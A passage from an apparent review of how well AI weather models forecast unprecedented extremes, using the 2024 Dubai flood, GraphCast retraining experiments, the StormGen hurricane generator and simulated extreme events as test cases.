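On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded the United Arab Emirates. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports a highest 24-hour reading of 259.5 mm, and 144 mm at Dubai Airport, about a year and a half's worth of rain. In ERA5, average rainfall over a 100 km by 100 km box around Dubai peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The previous maximum for that box was 33 mm, so the storm brought nearly twice as much rain as any event there in the AI models' training data.

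Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, compared AI forecasts with the ERA5 value:

| Forecast | Peak 12-hour rain around Dubai |
|---|---|
| ERA5 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast and AIFS, 5 days ahead | over 50 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | over 40 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

GraphCast and AIFS forecast rainfall well above the old local record five days ahead, so neither model is strictly capped at that record. A strict cap doesn't explain FuXi's low forecast either, because FuXi uses one network for its first five days, and that network forecast well above 33 mm one day ahead. The more likely cause is smoothing, which increases with lead time. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event quite accurately, but the study did not compare it with the AI models.

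The study distinguishes two ways a model could predict heavier rain than it has seen in a place. By *extrapolation*, it would learn from weaker storms near Dubai and extend the pattern to a stronger one. By *translocation*, it would learn from equally strong storms elsewhere that worked in the same way, and apply that knowledge to Dubai. The training data contain many such storms between 20° N and 50° N. The moist southerly flow into Dubai combined wind and humidity in a way that was outside the local range, although each was high but not unprecedented there. The rule Zhang and colleagues use checks one variable at a time, so it would not have flagged that air as unfamiliar.

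To find out which mechanism was at work, the team trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped rain from storms of the same type outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours, about the old Dubai maximum, and left the Dubai data unchanged. The forecast peak fell to slightly above 30 mm, whereas it should have stayed the same if the model had learned Dubai's rain only from Dubai. The forecast winds and pressure patterns remained good, and global errors in 72 test forecasts hardly changed.

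This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns about rain in one region to others, but weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate. The cyclone experiment withheld the strong storms, whereas the Dubai experiment kept them in the training data with incorrect rainfall of no more than 30 mm. The network then forecast about that much. A network trained without those storms might have done better or worse. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a clean test would mean training GraphCast from scratch, which they considered too expensive.

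Their other argument against extrapolation is that GraphCast forecasts too little rain even within its training range. They took the five wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, each with about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. The training data included such storms with up to 126 mm, yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm. For a Florida storm in December 2023, the forecast was about 60 mm against 90 mm in ERA5. Some of this shortfall is the forecaster's dilemma again, since they picked the storms for their extreme outcomes. The rest probably comes from smoothing, because neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than small ones and a heavy shower forecast in the wrong place counts as two errors. So a forecast that is too weak on a record does not by itself show that the model has reached the edge of its training data.

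In October 2026 the University of Chicago, where most of the team works, announced that AI weather models can predict unprecedented extreme events "by learning from other regions". That condition is essential because the Dubai storm had counterparts across the Northern Hemisphere, but a cyclone stronger than any on Earth since 1979 would have none.

The record tests in earlier sections use local thresholds, so most of the records have counterparts elsewhere in the training data. Those tests therefore mainly measure how well a model applies what it learned in one place or season to another. To measure extrapolation, a tester should also compare each record with similar weather worldwide in the training data, and report separately the few that exceed all of it.

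### A generative model and Hurricane Harvey

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that generates a storm's rainfall from beginning to end. Its developers ranked storms by duration and peak intensity together and left the 96 most extreme out of the training data, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017. Given the initial rainfall of each excluded storm, StormGen generated 32 versions of it, and many of these were longer and more intense than the storms in the training data.

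So a generative network can go beyond the combinations in its training data. But StormGen's developers set it to produce a storm of the extreme kind, as defined from the training data, and a forecaster would first have to know that such a storm was coming. The developers also excluded only combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data may have included storms that were nearly as intense but shorter, or nearly as long but weaker. This made StormGen's task easier than that of FourCastNet, which was trained without any strong tropical cyclones.

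### Simulated extremes as test cases

Forty years of data contain very few 1,000-year events, so testers have few to hold out of training. Physics-based models can simulate such events, and testers can then check whether an AI model started from the same state produces the same weather.

An early example, *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024), uses the 2017 atmospheric river that brought extreme rain to California and damaged the Oroville Dam. A physics-based model simulated the storm in today's climate, a cooler pre-industrial climate and a warmer future one. The study treated these simulations as the truth and measured how well AI models reproduced the differences between them. In the future climate, which was the harder test, two of the AI models, one of them using the network design behind FourCastNet, lost almost the entire difference within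 24 hours. In the milder pre-industrial test, the AI models still showed weaker differences than the physics-based model, especially over land.

Simulated truth avoids several problems with tests on real records. Testers don't have to choose between ERA5 and HRES-fc0, and they can generate as many events as their computing budget allows and control the size of the margin. But the test measures agreement with one physics-based model, including its errors. If that model makes storms too wet, an AI model that gets the rain right will score badly. The starting states also differ slightly from those in ERA5, so some of the error of an AI model trained on ERA5 may come from the change of dataset rather than from the extreme.

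The altered hurricanes of Hakim and Agrawal, described earlier, could also serve as test cases. Small changes to the starting state turned Fiona into a storm like Sandy and had similar effects on four other Atlantic hurricanes. A tester could start a physics-based model and several AI models from each altered state. If the physics-based model did not also produce the extreme storm, the storm might be an artefact of the model that made it.

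Testing forecast probabilities requires knowing how often such an event should happen, which neither method shows. Rare-event sampling can provide this. The tester starts many simulations with a physics-based model and, at regular intervals, replaces the runs moving away from the extreme with slightly altered copies of those moving towards it. Suppose the tester replaces half the runs in each of five rounds. Each final run then counts as 1/32 of an original run. If 10% of the final runs reach the extreme, and none of the stopped runs could have reached it, its probability is about 0.3%. Ordinary simulation would need hundreds of runs for each occurrence.

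The difficult part is judging early which runs are worth keeping. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses a fast AI emulator to help with this, alongside a physics-based climate model called PlaSim. The emulator only ranks the runs, and PlaSim simulates the extreme weather, so the emulator's errors reduce efficiency more than accuracy. Sun and colleagues suggest adding such events to the training data of AI models. Testers would have to hold some of them out, because an event a model has trained on can't show whether it can forecast unprecedented events.
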